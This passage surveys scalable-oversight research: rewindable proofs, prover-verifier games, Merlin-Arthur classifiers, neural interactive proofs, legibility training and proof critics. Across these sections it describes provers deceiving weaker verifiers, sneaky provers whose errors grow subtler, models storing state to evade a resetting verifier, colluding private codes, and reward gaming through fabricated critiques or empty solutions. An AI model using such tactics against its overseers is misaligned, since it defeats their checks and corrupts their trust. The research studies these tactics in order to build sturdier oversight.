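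Guan and colleagues prove that rewindable proofs can handle exactly the same problems as proofs with several provers that can't communicate. But the standard conversion to two provers can make the verifier much more likely to accept false claims. If the verifier in a rewindable proof asks 100 questions and accepts false claims at most a third of the time, the verifier in the two-prover version may accept them more than 99% of the time, and many repetitions are needed to bring that rate back down.

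The table compares the protocols, where n is the input length, m the output length, ℓ the number of oracle questions in the computation, D its depth and k its number of adaptive stages. The entries show how the required resources grow, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the extra work needed to reduce the error.

| Protocol | Condition | Soundness | Verifier's oracle questions | Verifier's time |
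|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity proof, questions fixed in advance | ε-robust computation | Statistical | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n |
| Proximity proofs with checksums | ε-robust computation | Statistical | k/ε | k(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Hashed list | ε-robust computation | Computational | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Committed polynomials | Low-degree oracle | Computational | 1 | n |
| Rewinding | ε-robust computation, prover the verifier can restore | Statistical | 1/ε | n + m + 1/ε, after preprocessing |

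Rewinding gives the verifier about the same running time as the hashed list without relying on cryptography. The honest prover's work also grows only in proportion to the size of the computation, whereas Chen and colleagues guarantee only that it is polynomial. However, the "statistical" guarantee in the last row covers a smaller set of provers. It allows the prover unlimited computing power but fails if the prover can store information anywhere the verifier doesn't restore. For example, a model could save each question to a file, over a network connection or with a second running copy, and retrieve it after being reset. The model would probably also use a separate program to encode the record, and the verifier would then have to restore that program's memory too.

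### Two experiments

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on the digit images from the first debate experiment, with an oracle based on the same kind of six-pixel judge. Given six random non-blank pixels and a candidate digit, the oracle returns whether the judge would choose that digit. The computation queries the oracle on many random sets of pixels from one image and takes a majority vote. The researchers ran it on 50 images, with between 2⁸ (256) and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) sets per image.

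The verifier made a median of about 76 queries to the oracle, and this number barely changed with the size of the computation. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size, so about 77 checks were enough to keep the chance of missing every wrong answer below 2⁻⁴¹. At the largest size, direct evaluation would have needed about 840,000 times as many queries.

| Sets of pixels | Verifier's oracle questions | Verifier's time, as a multiple of direct evaluation |
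|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39 |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 0.12 |

Checking the computation became faster than repeating it at about seven million sets. This comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage because the researchers had stored the judge's answers in advance, so direct evaluation only had to look them up, at about a quarter of a nanosecond each. If each answer required running a large model or asking a person, checking would become faster than repeating the computation at much smaller sizes. For large computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as this direct evaluation.

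The experiment measures the resources the protocol uses but doesn't show that the protocol was needed. As Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated the majority without any prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to determine later questions, and the computation in this experiment did neither. The researchers also chose images whose 256-set versions were at least 12.5% robust, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real tasks are robust enough.

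Their second experiment measured how much prover time rewinding saves compared with cryptography. It used Flock, a proof system for checking large batches of evaluations of the cryptographic hash function BLAKE3. These evaluations involve no oracle. The researchers kept Flock's underlying proof protocol but replaced the cryptographic commitments with rewinding. The new prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest test.

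Part of the gain comes from not having to hash or fully encode the record, and the rest from a lower security setting. A cheating Flock prover can keep trying in private until it finds a proof that passes, so Flock has to make each attempt extremely unlikely to succeed. A rewindable prover gets one attempt per run, with the verifier watching, so the researchers could accept an error of about 2⁻⁴².

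The provers in both experiments were ordinary programs, and the researchers did not count the resources used to save and restore them. The verifier restores the prover before every question, which for a large model means copying its state each time. Nobody has yet measured the resources this would take with a real model.

### What the verifier has to know in advance

The guarantee for rewindable proofs covers only inputs on which the computation is robust, and the verifier may not know which inputs those are. Suppose 501,000 of a million answers are "yes", and the output is the majority answer. A prover can reverse the output by changing just over 0.1% of the answers and still pass 459 random checks about 63% of the time. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob could object that the argument is too sensitive. The single-prover protocols assume robustness, so somebody has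 to establish it separately.

An honest prover also has to know the oracle's answers almost perfectly, because the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. If the oracle is a person and the model predicts her answers with 99% accuracy, it will pass all 459 checks less than 1% of the time, even when its output is right. A verifier might be able to tolerate some mismatches if the computation were robust enough. Both teams also model the oracle as a fixed function, so their designs can't represent the disagreements between people that doubly-efficient debate treats as random.

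Rewinding also requires preprocessing, in which the verifier reads the full description of the computation once and stores a summary. This takes about as long as running the computation. Guan and colleagues argue that preprocessing suits oversight, where developers would apply one fixed procedure to many inputs. The verifier can skip this step if the computation has a short description, as the majority vote did.

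The most restrictive condition is that somebody must write out the whole procedure before the protocol starts, including every point at which it consults human judgement. In a debate, by contrast, Alice can decide how to break up a question as she goes. With a single prover, checking whether a company has broken a law would require specifying in advance which passages of the records to look at, what to ask about each one and how to combine the answers. The prover then shows only that it carried out this procedure correctly. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify work on tasks that people don't know how to do themselves and so can't write a procedure for.

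## Can the verifier be trained alongside the prover?

Single-prover protocols can check only procedures that somebody has written out in full. A *prover-verifier game* replaces the written procedure with training. Developers train two neural networks together on questions whose answers they know. The prover learns to convince the verifier, and the verifier learns to judge correctly. The aim is for the verifier to learn a reliable way of checking without anyone having to design it by hand.

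### A prover that always argues for "yes"

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game and tried it on small puzzles. One puzzle uses a grid of 10 by 10 red and blue pixels and asks whether it contains a blue plus sign three pixels across. The verifier can process only part of the grid, so it needs advice on where to look. Each round has three steps:

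1. The prover examines the whole grid and sends the verifier one message, made up of numbers.
2. The verifier uses the message and the part of the grid it can see to give a probability p that the answer is "yes".
3. If the true answer is "yes", both networks have a loss of −log p. If it is "no", the verifier's loss is −log(1 − p), but the prover's is still −log p.

Training adjusts each network to reduce its own average loss. If there is a blue plus and the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, both losses are about 0.11. If there is no blue plus and the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the verifier's loss is 0.22 and the prover's is 1.61. The prover's loss always falls as the probability of "yes" rises, so the prover helps the verifier when "yes" is right and works against it when "yes" is wrong. The first case corresponds to completeness and the second to soundness.

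In a good outcome, the prover sends the position of the blue plus, and the verifier outputs "yes" only if it finds one there. The prover can't change the pixels, whatever position it sends.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

Training can also settle on useless strategies. Suppose half the grids contain a blue plus and the verifier can't tell which without help. If the prover sends random numbers and the verifier ignores them and always answers 0.5, both losses are log 2, or about 0.69. Neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone, because the verifier would only be reading noise and the prover's better messages would still be ignored. Such an outcome is called a *Nash equilibrium*.

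In a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits first, the useless outcome disappears if that player is the verifier. The verifier can commit to looking wherever the message points and saying "yes" only if it sees a blue plus. The prover's best response is to point to the plus whenever there is one, and the verifier's loss falls to zero. Ignoring the messages is no longer the verifier's best choice. (In prover-estimator debate, it is the prover that commits first.)

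Having the prover commit first doesn't work here, because the verifier then learns to use any information in the messages, including signs that the answer is "no". Suppose the messages let the verifier answer 0.9 for half the grids and 0.1 for the other half. The prover's average loss is then (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.20, compared with 0.69 if its messages reveal nothing, so it does best by sending noise. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic.

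The verifier must also commit to a strategy before it sees the question. Otherwise it could choose "always yes" or "always no" to suit each training question and never learn to check anything. The two players' choices and the arrival of the question can be ordered in eight ways. Anil and colleagues prove that in two of these orders, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. In both, the verifier chooses first and the question arrives later. The proof assumes the players have access to a protocol that never makes a mistake.

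In their experiments, Anil and colleagues trained for a Nash equilibrium instead of a verifier-first one, because working out how the prover would respond to every change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. Every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could train first and test afterwards whether the verifier held up. They froze the verifier, then either continued to train the prover or searched directly for messages that would fool the verifier. On the grids, the verifier rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of false claims backed by messages found through direct search. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. (The published tables call this figure "precision", but both verifiers accepted every true claim, which makes zero precision impossible. It must be the share of false claims rejected, which the captions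 call "specificity".) They caution that other, hard-to-find messages may still fool the verifier.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) divides the prover's two roles between two networks. One, Merlin, picks a few features of an input, such as some pixels from a photograph, to help the verifier, Arthur, name the right class. The other, Morgana, picks features to make Arthur name the wrong one. Arthur sees only the chosen features, doesn't know who chose them, and may answer "don't know".

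Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. Suppose the photographs show boats or islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both. Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, but on evidence unrelated to the answer. Morgana can exploit this by showing the sky from a photograph of a boat. Arthur then has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin has to find evidence that distinguishes boats from islands.

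The main theorem guarantees a minimum *precision* for Merlin's evidence. Pick an input at random and note which features Merlin shows. Then pick another input at random from those that contain the same features. Precision is the probability that the two belong to the same class. It is 1 if the evidence settles the class, and one half if the evidence is worthless and there are two equally common classes. The guarantee is

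precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

Here ε_c is how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features, and ε_s is how often Morgana makes him name the wrong one. Each is the rate for the class where it is higher, and developers can measure both on test data. B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The other two quantities, α and κ, are harder to measure.

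The relative success rate, α, compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on inputs that contain features Merlin relies on. A weak Morgana would make Arthur look sound when he isn't. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test a company's hiring classifier with her own Morgana, but this works only if her Morgana has as much computing power as the company's Merlin. Debate also depends on a capable opponent.

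The *asymmetric feature correlation*, κ, measures a quirk of the data that can make worthless evidence look reliable. Suppose the first class has six pictures, each of a different fish, and a seventh showing six different fruits. The second has six pictures, each of a different one of those fruits, and a seventh showing all six fish. If Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur is right on 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can fool him only on the other two. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so Arthur learns nothing about the class from seeing one. In this example κ is 6.

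The guarantee weakens quickly as κ grows. If ε_c is 5%, ε_s is 2%, and α and B are both 1, precision is at least 93% when κ is 1, 84% when κ is 6, and 27% when κ is 100. The last guarantee is useless because even worthless evidence would have 50% precision.

Nobody knows how to confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of possible features in an input, but that number is enormous if any set of pixels counts as a feature. They conjecture that even when κ is large, Merlin would struggle to work out which features to exploit. The theorem also assumes that there are only two classes and every input clearly belongs to one of them.

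The researchers tested the design on census records by training a classifier to accept only men while penalising Merlin for revealing a person's sex. When Arthur didn't have to resist Morgana, Merlin evaded the penalty by showing "education" for men and "working hours" for women. When Arthur did have to resist her, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A heavier penalty stopped him, but accuracy then fell to 45%, about chance, so the classifier no longer discriminated. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the records because both correlate strongly with sex and Merlin could have used them to signal it. Morgana prevents Merlin and Arthur from inventing a code, but not from using a correlation that exists in the data.

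On pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the guaranteed minimum. The guarantee was close to the measured value when Merlin could show many pixels and much weaker when he could show only a few.

In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) extend the method to larger images by having Merlin and Morgana choose from a list of recognisable concepts produced by another model, instead of from pixels. They extend the bound to several classes by treating each class in turn as a two-way choice between that class and any other. They say that α and κ can't in general be estimated from data. The theory motivates their design, but their experiments don't measure the guarantee.

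### One framework for all these games

Hammond and Adam-Day describe debate, Merlin-Arthur classifiers and the one-message game as versions of a single kind of game. The designer specifies the players, the channels between them, who may speak in each channel at each turn, and each player's loss. The deciding verifier's loss must be lowest when it gives the true answer. This verifier must be unable to find that answer alone, while any prover could. The provers' losses must also conflict with the verifier's at least sometimes.

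The framework exposes a weakness in the one-message game of Anil and colleagues. Their theorem covers only protocols with no soundness error, which can prove only claims in NP, so it excludes the protocol for showing that two graphs differ. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that if the verifier is allowed some error, a protocol can be valid without being an equilibrium of the one-message game, or an equilibrium without being valid.

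One example shows that a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium. In it, the prover claims that a number from 0 to 3 is odd. The verifier always accepts the message 1, accepts 0 with probability 3/8 and 2 with probability 5/8, and never accepts 3. If the prover sends 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, the verifier accepts every true claim. None of the three prover strategies in the example gets a false claim accepted more than 5/8 of the time, so the protocol is valid. But it isn't an equilibrium, because the prover would do better to send 2 when the number is 2.

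An equilibrium that isn't a valid protocol would be more worrying, because training could lead to it. The example given for this case doesn't work as printed, since the prover has a better response than the one assigned to it. The underlying problem is easy to show without a prover, though. The losses in the one-message game are averages, so training can sacrifice a true claim, or tolerate a rare false one, to do better on common examples. Suppose 10% of the training examples are a certain true claim, 80% are a common false claim and 10% are a rare false claim, and the verifier has to choose between two strategies:

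| Strategy | Accepts the true claim | Accepts the common false claim | Accepts the rare false claim | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Second | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.14 |

The first strategy is a valid protocol because it accepts the true claim more often than either false one, and repetition would make it reliable. The second has a much lower average loss, so training would lead to it. But it accepts the true claim and the rare false claim equally often, so repeating it would not help distinguish them.

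### Valid proofs as equilibria

Hammond and Adam-Day propose a game called *nip*, short for neural interactive proof, in which the verifier can question the prover over many rounds. The verifier's loss is c + s and the prover's is c − s, where c is the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and s is its highest on any false one. The prover therefore gains when the verifier accepts claims, whether they are true or false.

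For any problem that has a valid proof protocol, they prove that the valid protocols are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game when the verifier commits first. The proof sets the verifier's tolerance so that the approximate equilibria include outcomes with c + s below 1, which is the definition of a valid protocol. The theorem therefore confirms that the game rewards valid protocols, but it doesn't make them easier to find.

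They also define two extensions. In *mnip*, a second prover has the same loss as the first. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during questioning, so the verifier can compare their answers. The corresponding theorem still holds if we treat the provers as one player choosing a joint strategy.

The other extension makes the proof *zero-knowledge*, meaning that the verifier learns whether the claim is true and nothing else. Training adds two networks, a dishonest verifier that questions the prover to extract information and a simulator that knows the right answer and tries to produce the same conversations without access to the prover. If the simulator succeeds, the real conversations contain nothing the verifier couldn't have produced itself once it knew the answer. The prover is penalised when the simulator fails, but it has to prioritise valid proofs, since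 otherwise it could keep everything secret by always sending the same message. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that this could stop outsiders from copying a model by questioning it, or stop AI systems from acquiring private information or dangerous capabilities from one another.

Their comparison of the protocols gives the complexity class each could reach in theory:

| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds | Complexity class | Zero-knowledge |
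|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-message game | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP | No |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | Many | PSPACE | No |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA | No |
| nip | 1 | 1 | Many | PSPACE | No |
| mnip | 2 | 1 | Many | NEXP | No |
| Zero-knowledge nip | 1 | 3 | Many | PSPACE | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge mnip | 2 | 3 | Many | NEXP | Yes |

The verifier's decision counts as a round, so the one-message game has two rounds. The three verifiers in the last two rows include the dishonest verifier and the simulator.

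### Training for the worst case

Developers can't measure the worst case directly because they have only a finite set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that training on average performance can be enough if the problem is regular. Roughly, this means that similar inputs lead to similar error rates, and that inputs close to the worst case are common enough to appear in the training data. These conditions are hard to rely on when the prover writes the input, such as code it submits for checking, because it could look for an unusual program that the verifier has never seen.

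Another approach is to train an adversary that searches for true claims the verifier rejects and false claims it accepts. This provably leads to the same equilibria as the worst-case losses. But the adversary has to be able to produce any input, and somebody has to know whether each claim is true.

Reaching an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first is also difficult. The prover has to adapt fully to each change in the verifier, so in theory the prover should be updated faster than the verifier. Anil and colleagues did the opposite in their simplest experiment, updating the verifier five times for every update to the prover. Hammond and Adam-Day describe more advanced training methods that they say would bring the experiments closer to the theory, but they didn't use them.

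### Experiments with graphs and code

In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs have the same structure. The dataset had 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each, and the verifier's network had too few layers to distinguish all the pairs on its own. With nip, verifiers learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. The other protocols brought no improvement.

The task suited nip, as Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge. The verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, which the prover can do reliably only if the graphs match. A verifier that sends no messages can't use this method, and the method is harder to learn with two provers. In theory, one message giving the complete renaming of the points would be enough to prove that the graphs match, but each message in the experiment named only a pair of points.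 The result therefore shows the value of asking questions when messages are very short, but doesn't establish that nip is better in general.

The second experiment was closer to real oversight. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program solved a programming problem. The dataset had 4,877 problems, each with a correct human-written solution and a copy with a subtle bug inserted by GPT-4o-mini. The median change was seven characters. In nip, the prover argued for accepting the program whether or not it was correct. The researchers trained both models for eight rounds by *expert iteration*, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on conversations in which it succeeded.

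Every protocol was more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Nip and mnip did best, improving accuracy by around 11%. To estimate worst-case performance, the researchers ran each test example ten times and counted the examples on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and mnip did best. But the test used only a fixed set of examples and the prover from training. Unlike Anil and colleagues, the researchers did not train a new prover against the frozen verifier, so the result gives little evidence about soundness.

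Debate did worse than nip, partly because its verifier rejected too many programs. Hammond and Adam-Day think it rejected so many because arguing that a program has one bug is easier than arguing that it has none. Expert iteration made the problem worse. If a verifier rejects almost everything, nearly all of its correct verdicts are rejections, so training on those verdicts teaches it to reject even more.

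They corrected this with *stabilised* expert iteration. They replaced the verifier's verdict with the true answer in 80% of the training conversations at first, falling gradually to none, and trained on those conversations whether or not the verifier had been right. This improved the worst-case measure for every protocol, and debate did particularly well. Average accuracy rose for some protocols and fell for others, though not by much. The lone verifier became much more accurate, so its gap with nip and mnip must have narrowed. Part of the original 11% gain therefore probably came from a flaw in the baseline's training.

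These games also train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that this could make models better at manipulating people.

### Why the complexity class doesn't carry over

The classes in the table describe what each protocol could do with a prover of unlimited computing power and a verifier that uses the best efficient strategy on inputs of any length. A trained network has a fixed size and learns from a limited set of examples. Because nip is a PSPACE protocol, a good verifier strategy exists for every problem in PSPACE, but a given network may not be able to represent it, and training may not find it. In the code experiment, mnip was about as accurate as nip despite its larger class, and nip was more accurate than debate although both are in PSPACE.

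Hammond and Adam-Day say that their methods are not as strong in machine learning as interactive proofs are in cryptography, and that nobody should treat them as a guarantee of safety yet. They call for theorems about how network size and the amount of data affect what a weak verifier can check. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, they also say that training algorithms still need much improvement.

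### Where the true answers come from

All these games need true answers to train the verifier. For the graphs, the researchers knew the answers because they had generated the pairs themselves. For the code, they had human solutions and automatic tests. *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) relies on school mathematics problems with known answers and leaves training with few or no known answers to later work. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) even gives the right answer to the network that argues for wrong ones, so that it can avoid that answer.

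Scalable oversight is meant for tasks on which known answers are scarce. To train a verifier on legal contracts, developers would need many contracts that experts had already read in full and judged. They could instead train it on easier tasks and hope that its way of checking also works on harder ones. The code experiment didn't test this, because its test problems came from the same dataset as its training problems and its bugs came from GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model's own mistakes might look very different. Debate training doesn't have the same need for known answers, since the judge's verdict can serve as the reward, as it did in the 2026 experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues on competition-style math problems. But the judge must then be reliable enough without being trained on the task.

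Developers can also do without training answers by using existing language models without further training. *Trust but Verify* (2026) takes this approach and claims no formal completeness or soundness. It tests only whether the verifier's verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. The strong results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, were in physics and chemistry, where the verifier had enough subject knowledge to keep challenging the prover over many rounds.

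## Does training against a weak verifier make answers easier for people to check?

In a prover-verifier game, the prover learns to write answers that the verifier network can check. This helps human overseers only if those answers are also easy for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether they are, using a large language model that solved grade-school maths problems. They use *legibility* to mean how easily a person or a weaker model can check a solution.

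In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first rewarded a large model only for correct final answers. The model got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given only 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less optimised ones. Longer solutions are harder to check in that time, which may explain part of the difference.

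### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner and colleagues then trained the large model against a small verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. A prompt tells the prover which of two roles to play. In the *helpful* role it should solve the problem correctly, and in the *sneaky* role it should write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Each round works as follows:

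1. The researchers train a fresh copy of the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. The examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train a fresh copy of the prover on a separate set of problems. It writes several solutions to each problem in the same role, and the verifier scores them.
3. A solution that scores no higher than the group's average earns −1. One that scores higher earns the difference if its answer suits the role, and loses the difference if it doesn't.
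4. The new solutions, including successful deceptions, join the verifier's training examples for the next round.

For example, if four sneaky solutions score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.5. The first earns 1.5 if its answer is wrong, and the second earns −0.5 if its answer is right. The other two earn −1 each.

A simpler reward, with a fixed penalty for every answer that didn't suit the role, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the role instead of checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout training with the simpler reward, but it did little better than chance by the last round with the reward described above.

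The verifier's size also mattered. Training went similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though poor training settings may also explain the result.

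To test soundness, the researchers froze the verifiers and trained new provers solely to fool them. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute and came from the second round or later, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Smaller verifiers remained vulnerable for more rounds, and the researchers say their attacks are far from a complete test.

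### Forty-five seconds per solution

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements without calculators or scratch paper. They saw right and wrong solutions from the starting model, from the model trained only for correctness, and from the helpful prover after each round. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them about as accurately as the starting model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. (The paper shows these accuracies only in charts.) The training therefore prevented the loss of legibility that correctness-only training caused, but it didn't make solutions easier to check than at the start. The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's accidental mistakes, not attempts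 to deceive.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors had one minute to judge each solution. They labelled a fairly high share correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. Fatigue could explain the decline, since they judged the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

Other evidence does suggest that the deceptions became subtler. GPT-4 graded short portions of the sneaky solutions, and the average grade rose over the rounds while the worst portion of each solution stayed poor. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover reaches the last step correctly and then claims that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, its arithmetic is right, but it makes Shawna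 five times as old as Aliya, an error that a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, with no assigned roles. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but human accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds. The sneaky role may therefore help make solutions easier for people to check, but the human data come from the same flawed pilot.

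Kirchner and colleagues tested only grade-school maths. Their method needs known answers and reasons that can be put into words, unlike recognising a face, which people can do without being able to explain how. The researchers hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write legibly on subjects without known answers.

### The price of a readable answer

The prover trained for legibility solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. OpenAI says this prover kept half the improvement from correctness-only training, which would put the starting model at around 40%.

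Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar trade-off in 12 newer models, using problems in mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission logic. They showed two much weaker models part of the reasoning behind a correct answer and measured how often these could finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on this measure, and more accurate models tended to do slightly worse (correlation −0.39). But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, came first, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

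Their measure tests whether reasoning helps a weak model reach a right answer, not whether it helps the model notice a wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that the measure also predicts how well weak models can verify reasoning in mathematics and logic. The link was weaker where the reasoning depended on facts, so results from mathematics may not carry over to fields such as medicine or law.

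### A solver and a translator

The loss of accuracy in the 2024 experiment may be larger than necessary, because the prover reasoned in the same text that the verifier read, so making that text readable restricted how the prover could reason. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to write up the result. They also warned that training pressure on a model's reasoning might teach it to hide its intentions, which is another reason to separate the two tasks.

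Kim and Lee turned this suggestion into a *decoupled* prover-verifier game. They train a *solver* only to get answers right and then freeze it. A second model, the *translator*, rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong answer in its sneaky role. As before, the verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the protocol is complete and sound.

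On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the faithful translator 56.9%, and a prover trained with the paper's version of the older game 22.3%. The translator's accuracy follows almost directly from the design, because it copied the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and so had to be about as accurate.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Their comparison with the older game also favors the new one, because their version of the older prover had to write its solution without reasoning first, which they acknowledge may have been another main cause of the tax. The experiments used small, old models, with Llama-2-7B (2023) as solver and translator and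 Qwen2-1.5B (2024) as verifier.

Another difficulty with the design is that when the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer. In training, the translator gets no reward for making such an answer convincing, but in use it isn't told which answers are wrong.

The translator also counts as "faithful" if it keeps the solver's final answer, even if it justifies that answer with reasoning the solver never used. This does little harm in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It matters more if a model recommends refusing a loan and the translator gives respectable reasons that played no part in the decision.

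### Critics of proofs, and critics of the critics

Both of these games sort solutions by their final answers. But a proof often has no final answer to compare, and faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier to judge the reasoning in proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

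1. Mathematicians score proofs of competition problems: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learns to list a proof's flaws and predict its score.
2. A verifier could earn full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws. A *meta-verifier*, trained on mathematicians' ratings of such critiques, therefore checks whether the flaws are real. Its rating multiplies the verifier's reward.
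3. A *generator* writes a proof and a critique of its own proof. The verifier's score for the proof has a weight of 0.76 in its reward, and the accuracy of the self-critique has a weight of 0.24.

The generator earns more for admitting that a proof failed than for bluffing, and more still for solving the problem. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator accurately admits that it is worthless, and nothing if the generator claims full marks for it. A correct proof with an accurate self-critique earns 1.

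As the generator improved, the researchers labeled new proofs automatically by having the verifier write many critiques of each proof and the meta-verifier check those critiques. In the last two training rounds, these labels entirely replaced human ones.

Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality score of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without reducing the accuracy of the predicted scores. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, so part of the increase may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly. The competition results are stronger evidence, because mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. These results required a lot of computation,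 with at least 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each initial proof.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls this training "debate-like" because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. However, neither critic is rewarded for defeating the other, and no prover deliberately writes false proofs. The final model also writes and checks proofs itself, so the verifier isn't a weaker overseer. The work shows that trained critics can make a prover more capable, but it doesn't test whether people find the proofs easier to check.

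*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging about models as checkers. Experts with doctoral-level training labelled 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems, and the researchers asked other models to judge the same proofs.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
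| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

A model that is good at writing proofs isn't necessarily good at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best of the 11 models tested at writing undergraduate-level proofs, but when checking proofs, it accepted more than 60% of the invalid ones. This error rate is probably higher than it would be for typical proofs, because the researchers selected proofs on which an earlier verifier gave inconsistent verdicts.

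Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, using a meta-verifier's ratings as the reward. The verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks accept it. If a single check accepts an invalid proof 60% of the time and the errors are independent, all eight accept it only 1.7% of the time. The same rule would reject about a third of valid proofs if each check accepted 95% of them. Repetition also helps much less with flaws the model is prone to miss, because it may miss them every time. The 64 critiques in DeepSeek's system have the same weakness.

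*V₁* (2026) warns that a single model trained both to solve and to verify may start producing empty solutions, because it can earn a high reward for correctly judging them to be wrong. To prevent this, the verifier was trained only on pairs that included at least one correct solution.

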